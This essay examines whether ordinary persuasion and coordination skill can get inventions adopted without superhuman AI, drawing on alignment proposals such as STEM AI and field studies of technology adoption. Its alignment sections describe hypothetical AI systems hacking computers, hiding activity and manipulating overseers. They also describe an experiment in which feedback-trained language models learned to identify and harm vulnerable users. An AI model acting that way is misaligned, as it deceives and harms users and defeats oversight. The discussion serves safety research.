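# Whether adopting new technology needs only near-human persuasion and coordination skill

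## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building AI systems that far outdo any person at science, engineering and mathematics but learn as little as possible about people. They reason that a system without a working understanding of how people think should be bad at deceiving them but could still invent useful things. We call such a system a science-only AI.

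The claim is that ordinary human skill at persuasion and coordination is enough to get a new technology adopted, meaning that people or organisations put it into regular use. Inventions do no good until then, and adoption involves ministries, companies, courts, clinics and customers. A science-only AI can't deal with any of these, so people have to, perhaps with help from weaker AI assistants. If the claim is right, people can benefit from an AI with a superhuman understanding of biology without needing one with a superhuman understanding of people.

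In a hypothetical case, a science-only AI designs a tuberculosis vaccine that works, costs fifty cents a dose, and keeps for a month without a fridge. When the design is complete, nobody has received a dose, and much of the remaining work isn't biology.

Some of the work of getting a new vaccine adopted is advocacy. A health minister has to be persuaded to fund it with money that hospitals also want, doctors who remember an earlier product going wrong have to be won over, and parents have to bring their children in. Some of the work is drafting documents, such as the trial protocol, the application to the medicines regulator, the new vaccination schedule, and the rule on who pays if a bad batch injures someone. Coordinating the stakeholders may be the hardest part. The manufacturer won't build a plant without a purchase order, the fund that would pay won't sign one before the vaccine is approved,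 and the regulator wants data from the plant before approving it. Each position is sensible, but somebody has to get everyone to move at roughly the same time.

The AI that does jobs like these is a human-facing assistant, separate from the system that designed the vaccine. This division of labour looks workable if the assistants and the people they work for need only ordinary skill at persuasion and coordination. Otherwise the vaccine goes unused, and the owners of the science-only AI have a strong reason to start teaching it about people.

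### Why keep an AI from learning about people?

One version of the idea comes from *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want). It describes an AI that models minds only in as much detail as an approved class of models allows. Such an AI would still understand material objects and technology extremely well, which the entry treats as enough for some game-changing achievements. A commenter on the entry thought it would be "shocking" if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The commenter also argued that if an AI is nearly under control but goes wrong once it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble some other way.

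Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a fuller case for caution in their February 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. A human model is any part of an AI system that represents what people want, believe, approve of or will do. One of their examples is a machine-learning model that predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. They distinguished what this model captures, such as approval or what looks good to somebody with limited time, from what people would want on reflection. Many of the best-known alignment methods include human models because human values are so hard to write down directly.

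Their argument about manipulation assumes that the first very capable system may contain mistakes. Its builders may have a sound theory of safe AI and still implement it badly. The system might then do something they would forbid, such as breaking into computers they thought secure, hiding its activity, or manipulating them. A good psychological model of people would make all of this much easier, because the system could use it to predict what mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will respond to its actions. A system with the same bug but no such model might have much less success.

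They put the point in terms of design space, the set of all systems one might build, with similar designs lying near each other. A bug moves the finished system some distance from the intended one. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", they wrote. An AI that predicts people accurately in order to serve them needs only a small change to become one that predicts them accurately in order to steer them. Something similar holds for goals. If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in an objective about solving puzzles, the result is probably a useless puzzle solver; the same slip in an objective built on human preferences could produce a system that works towards what people least want. So whatever the overall risk of a catastrophic bug, the very worst outcomes become likelier with human models on board, since those outcomes depend on information that the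 human models contain. (Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that people can check a design more independently when the designer doesn't know what they approve of.)

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, using users' feedback as the reward. In a therapy-like chat setting, as few as 2% of users were set up to give good feedback when they shouldn't. The model learned to identify those users from cues in their earlier messages, and it behaved harmfully with them and normally with nearly everyone else. This supports the idea that the step from predicting people to manipulating them can be short, and that no developer has to intend it. But the reward was human approval itself, so the experiment is weaker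 evidence about a system that knows a lot about people and gains nothing from pleasing them.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their case decisive, and the first difficulty they listed was making a system useful without human models. A system that models people has a direct source of information about what would be useful to them. Without it, someone has to translate each useful task into one that makes no reference to people, and only humans, or other systems that don't model humans, can do that. Even if the system then masters theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it is unclear how anyone would use that to bring about a better future. They wrote that giving people a superintelligent tool that doesn't encode their values does not obviously lead to a future where those values prevail. They also conceded that even abstract tasks reveal some information about the people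 who set them.

The vaccine is a fairly easy case for translation because its goal, preventing an infection, is close to purely biological. Its difficulties start after the biological work is done.

### STEM AI

The name STEM AI comes from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Under this proposal, developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which inspect what a model is computing, to make sure it isn't modelling anything outside those problems. Hubinger cited Kumar and Garrabrant for the motive, which is that a model without a complex picture of human behaviour would be far less able to trick anyone.

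Hubinger did not think the sandbox alone made the model safe. A model that considers only what is inside its sandbox could still create other models that consider what is outside it. He also thought that the best possible STEM AI, in the limit of training, would probably develop goals that put it in conflict with people. Developers would therefore need a further condition, such as preventing the model from pursuing goals internally at all, and he hoped this would be easier to enforce if the model had no models of humans.

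Hubinger also graded each proposal on competitiveness, which partly depends on whether the finished system can do what people wanted an advanced AI to do. He called this "perhaps one of the biggest sticking points" for STEM AI, because confining it to technical problems could massively limit its uses. He singled out alignment research as one gap. STEM AI can't help align the next AI, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans, and that rules out thinking about how to align AIs with them. Its inventions might even make dangerous AI easier to build.

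Yet Hubinger thought that using STEM AI on purely technical problems, such as protein folding or nanotechnology, could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could solve major social problems, for instance by curing serious illnesses. Anyone who wants advanced AI mainly for benefits like these might find STEM AI a perfectly acceptable substitute. But getting from a solved technical problem to a cured population requires all the work left over in the vaccine case, and he doesn't address that work when he discusses competitiveness.

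STEM AI is easy to confuse with Scientist AI, a proposal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has championed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the name *Scientist AI* for a system that has no goals of its own and outputs only its best estimates of how probable things are. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a mathematical safety case for it. Scientist AI restricts what the AI is trying to do, whereas STEM AI restricts what it knows about. In principle, a Scientist AI could therefore estimate the chance that a parliament rejects the vaccine, but a STEM AI could not.

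### The argument between Garrabrant and Shah

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, wrote in 2021 that AI systems without human models seemed likely to struggle with many useful tasks. Planning how to get an invention adopted looks like one of them, because a science-only AI cannot consider how society will respond to what it proposes. In the vaccine case, a person might think of starting with army recruits, or of asking a trusted trade union to announce the programme, and could then ask the AI for a suitable formulation. The AI would never come up with either idea itself. It can keep improving the technical steps of a plan, but the social steps will be only as good as its users make them. How much this matters depends on whether there are much better plans that people can't find, or can't find in time.

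*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a conversation in which the two tried to locate their disagreement. Garrabrant argued that developers might be able to train an AI to do science without human models, that this might be substantially safer, and that such an AI might be enough to "save the world". He gave the last possibility a "small but non-negligible probability", which he thought justified much more attention than the idea was getting. Saving the world here meant getting past the danger from advanced AI itself. That is much harder than getting one vaccine into clinics, so his low odds don't carry over to ordinary inventions.

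By then Garrabrant had also revised the manipulation argument. He still thought that modelling people and manipulating them were close, but he was now less concerned that a system would drift from one to the other by itself than that an overseer would struggle to tell them apart. He said that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a model thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from a model thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a model that thinks about humans legitimately from one that is trying to manipulate them. On this view, the safest rule is to forbid all thinking about people, because somebody might be able to enforce it.

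Shah was more optimistic about oversight and argued that the ban would limit it. The best way to catch bad reasoning may be for people to give feedback on how an AI reasons, not just on its results, but such feedback gives the system information about people. Shah guessed that it might multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten, a number he said he had made up, and add perhaps 1% to that in a sales or marketing AI, which already has plenty. A developer who insists on no human models therefore gives up some supervision in the fields where the ban is most practical. Shah also thought the science-only approach was lower-risk for systems somewhat smarter than people but much scarier for vastly smarter ones, because a system with goals might want resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about humans quickly. Overall, he rated the alternative built on human oversight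 more than a hundred times as likely to work.

Their views on what AI should be used for were fairly close. In his written summary, Shah agreed that it is worth pushing AI systems towards tasks that need little human modelling, "e.g. physics and engineering", ahead of sales and marketing. This is a milder proposal than a science-only AI, because it treats knowledge of people as a matter of degree and would mainly require developers to be selective about which skills they raise to superhuman levels first.

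The summary also says that the conversation mostly did not touch on whether systems without human models can do useful work, but audience members raised it in their questions. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, said that an AI unable to interact with people looked uncompetitive, and asked for a plausible story in which it helps. Garrabrant said he couldn't give a good one for physics as it exists today. Ben Pace suggested that somebody who had invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have gained great influence, ideally by providing enough value to others rather than by threats. Shah doubted it: "It just seems hard unless you're already a big power in the world." Pace and Shah were both guessing how much influence a technical lead gives an inventor who has no special skill with people.

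### The claim in four parts

Hubinger's hoped-for cures need somebody to get them adopted, and the idea that ordinary skill will do for this is really several ideas, which could fail separately:

1. Most adoption barriers yield to ordinary human skill. An adoption barrier is anything that keeps a working technology out of use, such as missing information, cost, conflicting interests, habit, law or distrust.
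2. Human-facing assistants have that skill in advocacy, drafting and coordination.
3. Those assistants can be weak and well understood, so that they don't bring back the danger the science-only AI was supposed to avoid.
4. Developers can separate the science from the social work, so that one system designs things people will use without modelling those people.

What counts as "ordinary" skill depends on the task. Near-human skill is performance within the range of competent human professionals at the same task, and superhuman skill is performance above that of the best professionals. A system might draft a regulatory application better than any lawyer but be worse than an average mediator at sensing when a delegation is bluffing, so calling the whole system "near-human" or "superhuman" wouldn't help anyone decide which tasks to give it. Because the comparison is with professionals, an AI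 that out-argues a random member of the public has not shown superhuman persuasion. Neither has one that writes ten thousand competent letters in an afternoon, although the volume may matter a great deal for other reasons.

The history of technology is the main test of whether ordinary skill can overcome barriers to adoption. Many working inventions sat unused for years, and what matters in each case is what ended the delay. Money, a new law or a patient negotiator would all fit the claim. A case counts against it only if skilled people tried and failed, and a deeper understanding of the people involved would have changed the outcome. A barrier that no amount of understanding could have removed may keep a vaccine from being adopted, but it gives no reason to build a superhuman persuader.

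The relevant evidence on the assistants' abilities comes from trials that compare AI systems with professionals at persuading, drafting or mediating. If the available assistants turn out to persuade better than any professional, they easily have the skill the claim requires, but it becomes harder to call them weak. Doing these jobs well also involves social modelling, which means predicting how particular people, groups and institutions will react and using the prediction to choose what to do. This is the ability that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep away from powerful systems.

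Safety testing has to determine whether assistants can be both weak and well understood, since small size alone does little to show that they are. In the 2024 feedback experiment, one of the models that learned to single out vulnerable users was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small for its time. An assistant would have a similar incentive if its developers rewarded it whenever a minister or a parent agreed. Developers would therefore have to watch both what they reward and the size of the model they use.

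Training experiments offer early evidence on whether a model can lack one field of knowledge but keep neighbouring ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train language models that know biology but not medicine. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens (words or fragments of words) in a large body of educational web text and kept the models from learning from them. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. The most thorough version of the method hurt the largest model's performance on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Deleting whole documents, a cruder approach, was equivalent to about a 30-fold cut. Token filtering had a greater effect on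 larger models.

That is somewhat encouraging for efforts to remove knowledge of people. But a classifier can find medical text by its vocabulary, whereas knowledge of people is spread through almost everything people write, including physics papers. A filter thorough enough to remove it might leave very little text to train on. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly remarked in 2019 that an AI trained in an artificially generated virtual world seemed much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video.

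Knowledge about people can also reach a science-only AI after training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material on biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted long attempts to train it back in, but they could still use such information when somebody supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. A science-only AI could likewise use information about people that its users supplied when they asked for a redesign. If they asked it to change a vaccine because nurses in one province distrust the injector, and attached the nurses' complaints, they would be giving it a small model of how those nurses think along with the engineering problem.

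## What stops a working technology from being adopted?

When people don't use an invention, it is often hard to tell whether they are ignoring something good or sensibly avoiding something that doesn't suit them. The most useful evidence therefore comes from field studies of innovations whose effects researchers had already measured. The innovations in these studies are modest: a tool for cutting artificial leather, and better letters from city governments. They were cheap, safe and legal, and nobody had a moral objection to them, so high cost, danger and principle can't explain any failure to adopt them.

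### Soccer balls in Sialkot

Manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan, produce about 30 million soccer balls a year. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) gave some of these firms a better cutting tool and reported the results in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*.

A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which a worker cuts from sheets of laminated artificial leather with a metal die and a hydraulic press. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, don't fit together without gaps, and even experienced cutters wasted 20–24% of each sheet when cutting them. The researchers paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but the consultant failed. Then one of the researchers noticed a different cutting pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. He and an architect used it to design a new die that cuts about 272 pentagons from a sheet instead of about 250.

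For the median firm, the new die reduced the cost of material for pentagons by 6.76%. Pentagons take up about a third of the material, and material makes up about 45% of the cost of a ball, so total costs fall by only about 1% (0.0676 × 0.33 × 0.45).

But the new die is slower. The researchers cautiously assumed that it doubles the time needed to cut pentagons and that the firm pays for all the extra time. Cutters' wages are only about 0.45% of costs, and a third of that is for cutting pentagons, so doubling the time adds 0.15% to costs. The net saving is a little over 0.8% of costs. Profit margins in the industry are about 8%, so profits would rise by around a tenth. The median firm would save about $413 a month and recover the one-off costs (the die, new printing screens and a matching die for another machine) in 43 days.

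In May 2012 the researchers gave 35 randomly chosen firms the die, a blueprint and a 30-minute demonstration. In the demonstration, each firm's own cutter kept cutting until he got 272 pentagons from a sheet, and none needed more than three sheets. Another 18 firms received cash equal to the die's value, and 79 received nothing. The researchers expected the 35 firms to start using the die quickly, and planned to study how it spread to the others.

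The new die hardly spread. By August 2013, 15 months later, only five of the 35 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it. One of the largest firms in the city, which had received nothing, had heard about the die and ordered 32. So the die worked, and at least one well-run business thought it was worth paying for.

In spring 2013 the researchers asked firms that weren't using the die to rank their reasons from a list of nine. Of the 18 that answered, ten said their main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to work with it. The cutters objected because the die was slower and more than 90% of firms paid them purely by the piece, so they would earn less per hour while the owner kept everything the firm saved on material. The large firm that had ordered 32 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus.

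Besides complaining, some cutters misled owners about the new die. In one factory, the owner believed that it yielded only two to four extra pentagons per sheet. His cutter privately told the researchers' survey team that he could get ten to twelve, then repeated the lower figure when the owner walked in. The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot. The cutter got 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes, and the firm later adopted the die.

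Atkin and colleagues used a simple model to explain why owners took advice from cutters who had an obvious reason to mislead them. If a new die saves no material, the owner and the cutter both want it if it speeds up the cutter's work, and neither wants it if it slows him down. They disagree only about a die that saves material but takes longer. An owner who can't judge dies himself therefore does fairly well by trusting his cutter, and loses out only when a slower, material-saving die comes along. An earlier innovation in Sialkot fits the model. In 1994 firms began using a much faster die that cut two pentagons at a stroke. All 14 owners who could remember the timing said they adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

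The researchers then tested the explanation by offering workers bonuses. In September 2013 they randomly split the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business. Sixteen firms got a reminder about the die and an offer of another demonstration. The other 15 got the same, but the researchers also explained to the owner why his workers might be resisting and offered a one-off bonus to one cutter ($150) and one printer ($120), about a month's earnings for each. To get the full bonus, the workers had to show the owner that they could use the new die well.

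Ten of the 15 owners accepted, including two who had already adopted the die. Of the other eight, five adopted it within six months. In the reminder group, none of the 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die did so in those six months, though one did later. The researchers estimated that the offer raised the chance of adoption by 32 percentage points in the short run and 27 after about a year.

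With only 31 firms, a few different decisions would have changed these figures a lot. The researchers therefore checked all of the roughly 26 million ways the random split could have come out, and none would have given a larger short-run effect. The result after a year is weaker. They also considered whether the payments had raised adoption simply by making it cheaper. In their simulations, a subsidy of that size would have raised adoption by at most 10 percentage points, unless owners had been almost certain that the die didn't work.

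This evidence comes from one city and one product. The researchers also gave firms little help after the demonstration, and a salesperson on commission might have pushed harder. They doubted that a harder push would have been enough, because owners who hear bad reports from their own workers may not let a salesperson in.

### City letters that worked and then stopped

Conflicting interests can't explain every failure. City officials sometimes let an improvement lapse even though they helped design it, saw it succeed, and had nothing to lose from it.

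DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019. The cities ran them with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses findings from psychology to improve public services. Most trials compared versions of a letter, postcard or email, such as one asking people to pay an overdue fine. On average, the new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%. Over a year starting in March 2021, the researchers asked each city department what it had sent after the trial, and got answers for all 73 trials.

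Cities kept using the new version they had tested in 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Adoption was 25% when the new version had done no better than the old one, and 30% when it had done better by a statistically significant margin. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest, but that difference could be due to chance.

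The best predictor of adoption, by far, was whether the city had already been sending something similar before the trial. Adoption was 67% (14 of 21) when the trial only changed the wording or layout of an existing communication, and 12% (6 of 52) when the city had started the communication for the trial. The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. It was about as large for emails and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, as for paper, so postage doesn't explain it.

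Their explanation is organisational inertia, an office's tendency to keep doing what it has a routine for. A letter that goes out every year already has a budget, a mailing list and someone assigned to send it, so improving it takes little time. A letter created for a trial has none of these once the trial ends. When cities failed to adopt a new communication, they nearly always sent nothing afterwards rather than choosing a worse version.

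The researchers also asked city officials what would most help them to adopt a successful change. Officials who had let such a change lapse answered for 25 trials, and another 45 answers came from officials outside the study. They said it would help most if decision-makers made the change a priority, ahead of technical help, training, staff and funding. Stronger evidence and simple reminders ranked last. One official explained that evaluation work came on top of people's regular jobs, and that it was dropped if their manager didn't expect it.

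If the cities had adopted every improvement with a positive effect, and the effects had lasted, the average gain would have been 2.70 percentage points. The actual average gain was 0.89 percentage points, about a third of that.

The researchers didn't assign cities at random to improve old letters or start new ones, so some unmeasured difference between the two groups could still affect the result. But the gap is large, and it remained when they controlled for the type of message, the policy area, the seniority of the staff involved and several other factors.

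### Why did telling Brazilian mayors help?

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about evidence. They worked with Brazil's national association of municipalities, which was holding a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. They invited 881 of the study's 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research into tax collection. A local presenter explained that reminder letters increase tax payment, gave the size of the effect in several trials, and showed a template letter. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

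Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the comparison group, 32% were sending some kind of tax reminder. Attending the session raised that by 10 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points, but answers from mayors and from their finance staff gave similar figures. Both mayors and finance staff had also come to hold more accurate beliefs about how well reminders work.

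So information changed policy in Brazil, while in the US cities better evidence barely affected it. The two results are compatible, for several reasons.

The studies answer different questions. Many Brazilian mayors may not have known how well reminders worked, and the experiment measured the effect of telling them. The US officials had run the trials and received reports on the results, so lack of information was no longer holding them back. Hjort and colleagues also defined adoption more broadly. They counted any tax reminder, including flyers and text messages, whereas the US study counted only the specific improvements that a city had tested.

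The studies also reached different people. A Brazilian mayor can tell the finance department to start sending letters, while the US researchers' contacts were often department staff who had to fit the new letter in around their other work. If officials mostly need someone above them to make the change a priority, then a session that persuades the person at the top addresses both the lack of information and the inertia. Neither study tested this directly.

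Existing routines may have mattered in Brazil as well. DellaVigna and colleagues re-analysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session had a much larger effect on the wording of letters in places that were already sending them. The estimate is rough, and they noted that another model fits the data about as well.

A 10 percentage-point increase also means that about nine in ten of the mayors who attended had the same policy they would have had anyway. The policy was very easy to adopt. Hjort and colleagues pointed out that it was cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and that the mayors heard about it from an organisation they trusted. They couldn't rule out that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, would have worked as well.

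### Organisations adopting AI

Offices adopting AI face similar problems, although it is less certain here that the technology suits every user. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) studies the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2, which has about 1,000 employees. It draws on 17 interviews from early 2026 and an October 2025 internal survey answered by 260 employees.

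Access wasn't the obstacle, since some 82% of respondents used AI at work and 38% used it every day. But use varied widely, even between departments doing similar-sounding work, with daily use at 56% in one editorial unit and 18% in another. The researchers attributed this partly to the kind of content each unit made and partly to its culture. Some of the low use may therefore have reflected a reasonable judgement that the tools weren't much help.

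The interviews suggested that informal opinion leaders often influenced adoption more than formal guidance. In one software team, an enthusiast had built AI into much of their work, while a colleague remained very sceptical. Then the team traced a fault in a live product to AI-generated code. The sceptic began checking the enthusiast's work more closely, and other developers became reluctant to review code they suspected AI had written. Eventually the enthusiast stopped pushing for AI. The team had written its own guidelines and agreed on several experiments, but ran none of them.

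This evidence comes from one company, and the finding about opinion leaders is the researchers' interpretation of a small number of interviews. Still, it suggests that a senior person's backing may not be enough. A manager at TV 2 told the researchers, "We cannot force people to use these tools". Managers can instruct someone to do a simple task like posting a letter, but an instruction can't do much about developers who don't trust each other's code.

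Seniority seems to help information spread. In *How Do Organizations Learn?*, Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma report a field experiment at the World Bank that gave research findings about generative AI to either senior or junior staff. The findings spread further when senior staff received them first. The experiment measured how the findings spread, but a colleague who hears about a finding may still not change how they work.

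The practical lesson from both organisations is to choose carefully who promotes a new technology. This takes some social modelling, because it requires knowing whom people listen to. But the people who work in an office usually know this already, and an assistant of ordinary ability could ask them.

### Would a superhuman adviser have seen the problem at once?

Sialkot looks at first like a counterexample to the idea that ordinary skill is enough. The researchers were capable economists who had visited the factories, yet they expected the die to catch on quickly. They took most of a year to ask firms why it hadn't, and 16 months to try the bonus. Understanding the people involved better is what finally helped. An adviser with superhuman insight into people might have predicted all of this from the pay system on the first day.

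That is probably true, and it would have saved over a year. But a person could easily have had the same insight. Writers on factory work had been describing since the 1890s how piece-rate workers hide information from their employers. The researchers found the cause by giving owners a list of possible reasons. One owner told the survey team that he had paid his cutter an extra 100 rupees (about $1) a day to make up for the slower die, and that this was "not a big deal", though the researchers couldn't confirm how much his firm had used the die. A competent assistant with a checklist that included "who earns less if this works?" would have had a good chance of catching the problem before anyone handed out a die.

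There was also no sign that understanding the problem was enough by itself. The researchers explained the conflict over pay to all 15 owners in the bonus group. Five who hadn't yet adopted the die went without the bonus, and none of them adopted it in the next six months. However, five firms are very few, and these may have been the ones with the least to gain.

Most owners also hadn't simply overlooked the option of changing how they paid workers. When the researchers later asked why they hadn't done so, the most common answer, from six of 18, was that workers would then expect extra pay for other things in future. Some said they hadn't thought of it, and an adviser could have helped them. The others were weighing a real cost, which a cleverer adviser wouldn't have eliminated but might have reduced by designing a cheaper deal.

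The US city study provides better evidence for the objection. Before publishing their results, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers but also staff of behavioural policy units and government workers, to predict them. The forecast for the overall adoption rate, 32%, was nearly right. But the forecasters expected an existing communication to raise adoption by only 11 pp, when the true difference was 55 pp. Government workers predicted 22 pp, which was closer but still far off. Experts evidently understand institutions rather poorly, so there is plenty of room for something to understand them better.

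The researchers corrected the experts' mistake by emailing and phoning city departments for a year and counting the answers, so correcting such mistakes doesn't necessarily require a superhuman mind. Their result suggests attaching a new technology to something the organisation already does, and anyone can now apply that advice without knowing much about psychology. For example, a health ministry can add the tuberculosis vaccine to an existing childhood appointment rather than set up a separate vaccination day.

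Superhuman foresight would help more where nobody can run a trial, ask around afterwards and try again. People in Sialkot and in the cities could do all three, and a wrong first guess mainly caused delay.

### What it takes to remove each barrier

The field studies provide little evidence about two important barriers, because their designs screened them out. City lawyers and communications teams had approved the US letters before the trials began, and the Behavioural Insights Team had abandoned 27 other trials because of logistical or bureaucratic obstacles. Cutting pentagons differently didn't require a licence. The tuberculosis vaccine, by contrast, has to get past veto players, the people or bodies who must agree before a change can happen. If the medicines regulator hasn't approved the vaccine, nurses' enthusiasm makes no difference. The regulator needs good data and a competent application,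 and then it has to decide.

Objections based on values are harder to overcome. A parent who objects to vaccination on principle may know all the facts, have nothing to lose financially and live near a clinic. Money and instructions are unlikely to change that parent's mind and may make things worse. If superhuman understanding of people offers a special advantage anywhere, this is a likely place, although some objectors will have thought the matter through and won't change their minds for anyone.

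In the table, the rows on law and values rest on the vaccine case, and the others draw on the field studies.

| Barrier | Example | What removes it | What the remedy mainly takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Mayors don't know how well tax reminders work | A short, clear briefing from a source they trust | Ordinary skill |
| Incentives | Cutters earn less per hour with the new die | Paying the people who lose out, or giving them a share of the gain | Resources, plus enough skill to find out who loses |
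| Inertia | A successful letter has no place in the office routine | Adding the change to an existing routine, or a senior person making it somebody's job | Authority, plus ordinary planning |
| Money and capacity | Staff have no time to learn a new tool, or no budget for it | Funding, staff, training and protected time | Resources |
| Legal veto | A regulator hasn't approved the vaccine | Good data and a competent application, or a change in the law | Authority, plus professional drafting skill |
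| Values | Parents object to vaccination on principle | Discussion, compromise or a different design, and sometimes nothing | Skill, possibly more than ordinary |

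## How much more does a superhuman persuader achieve than a skilled person?

Discussion can overcome some barriers to adoption, and AI systems have now beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's minds in written conversations. A health ministry might therefore want one of these systems to talk to every hesitant parent. The gain over using skilled people would depend on how much more persuasive the AI is, how long the effect lasts, and whether parents reply.

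### Experts against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

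Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human. Chats typically had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, and the researchers measured every shift in ratings against that group.

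| Persuader | Who they were | Preparation | Shift against control (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
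| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions | Choice of issues, about eight hours of paid research, some practice | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters | More research, plus eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13.9 |

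The AI figure comes from the first two experiments, and it falls by about 1 pp when the third is included. The gap between the AI and the uncoached debaters was 6.0 pp in the first experiment and 4.6 pp in the pooled data.

The human experts had good reasons to try hard. The top four in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. The selected laypeople and the debaters also got a bonus for each conversation, and the bonus was larger the closer they came to matching the AI.

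The coaching was also unusually generous. Debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved by only 1.0 pp, which could be due to chance. Even the best individual, one of the coached debaters, had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp, 4.0 pp below the AI's.

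In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and decided after the chat how much of it to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

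### The same AI at human speed

The AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. So in the second experiment the researchers added a slower AI, which wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one.

This is close to a direct comparison of near-human and superhuman skill, because the underlying models stayed the same. The estimated difference between the slow AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 pp (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slow AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. So superhuman skill added about 4 pp over the best human persuaders and 5.9 pp over the canvassers, who are a better match for an ordinary competent professional.

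Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the number of factual claims the AI can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slow one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 added about as much as going from 20 to 40. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was not statistically significant.

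People's ratings of the conversation fit this explanation. When the AI slowed down, they rated both its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their sense that it understood them fell by about 7 points. But the researchers didn't vary the number of claims independently of everything else, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown's effect. They also can't tell why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument a person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

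If they are right, the AI was superhuman mainly at supplying information quickly, rather than at understanding people deeply. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages tailored to the recipient had little more effect than one generic message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people in which personalising the arguments also added little. These results suggest that useful assistants may not need superhuman social modelling. The models may still have used what they know about people, since they had to choose which facts to offer.

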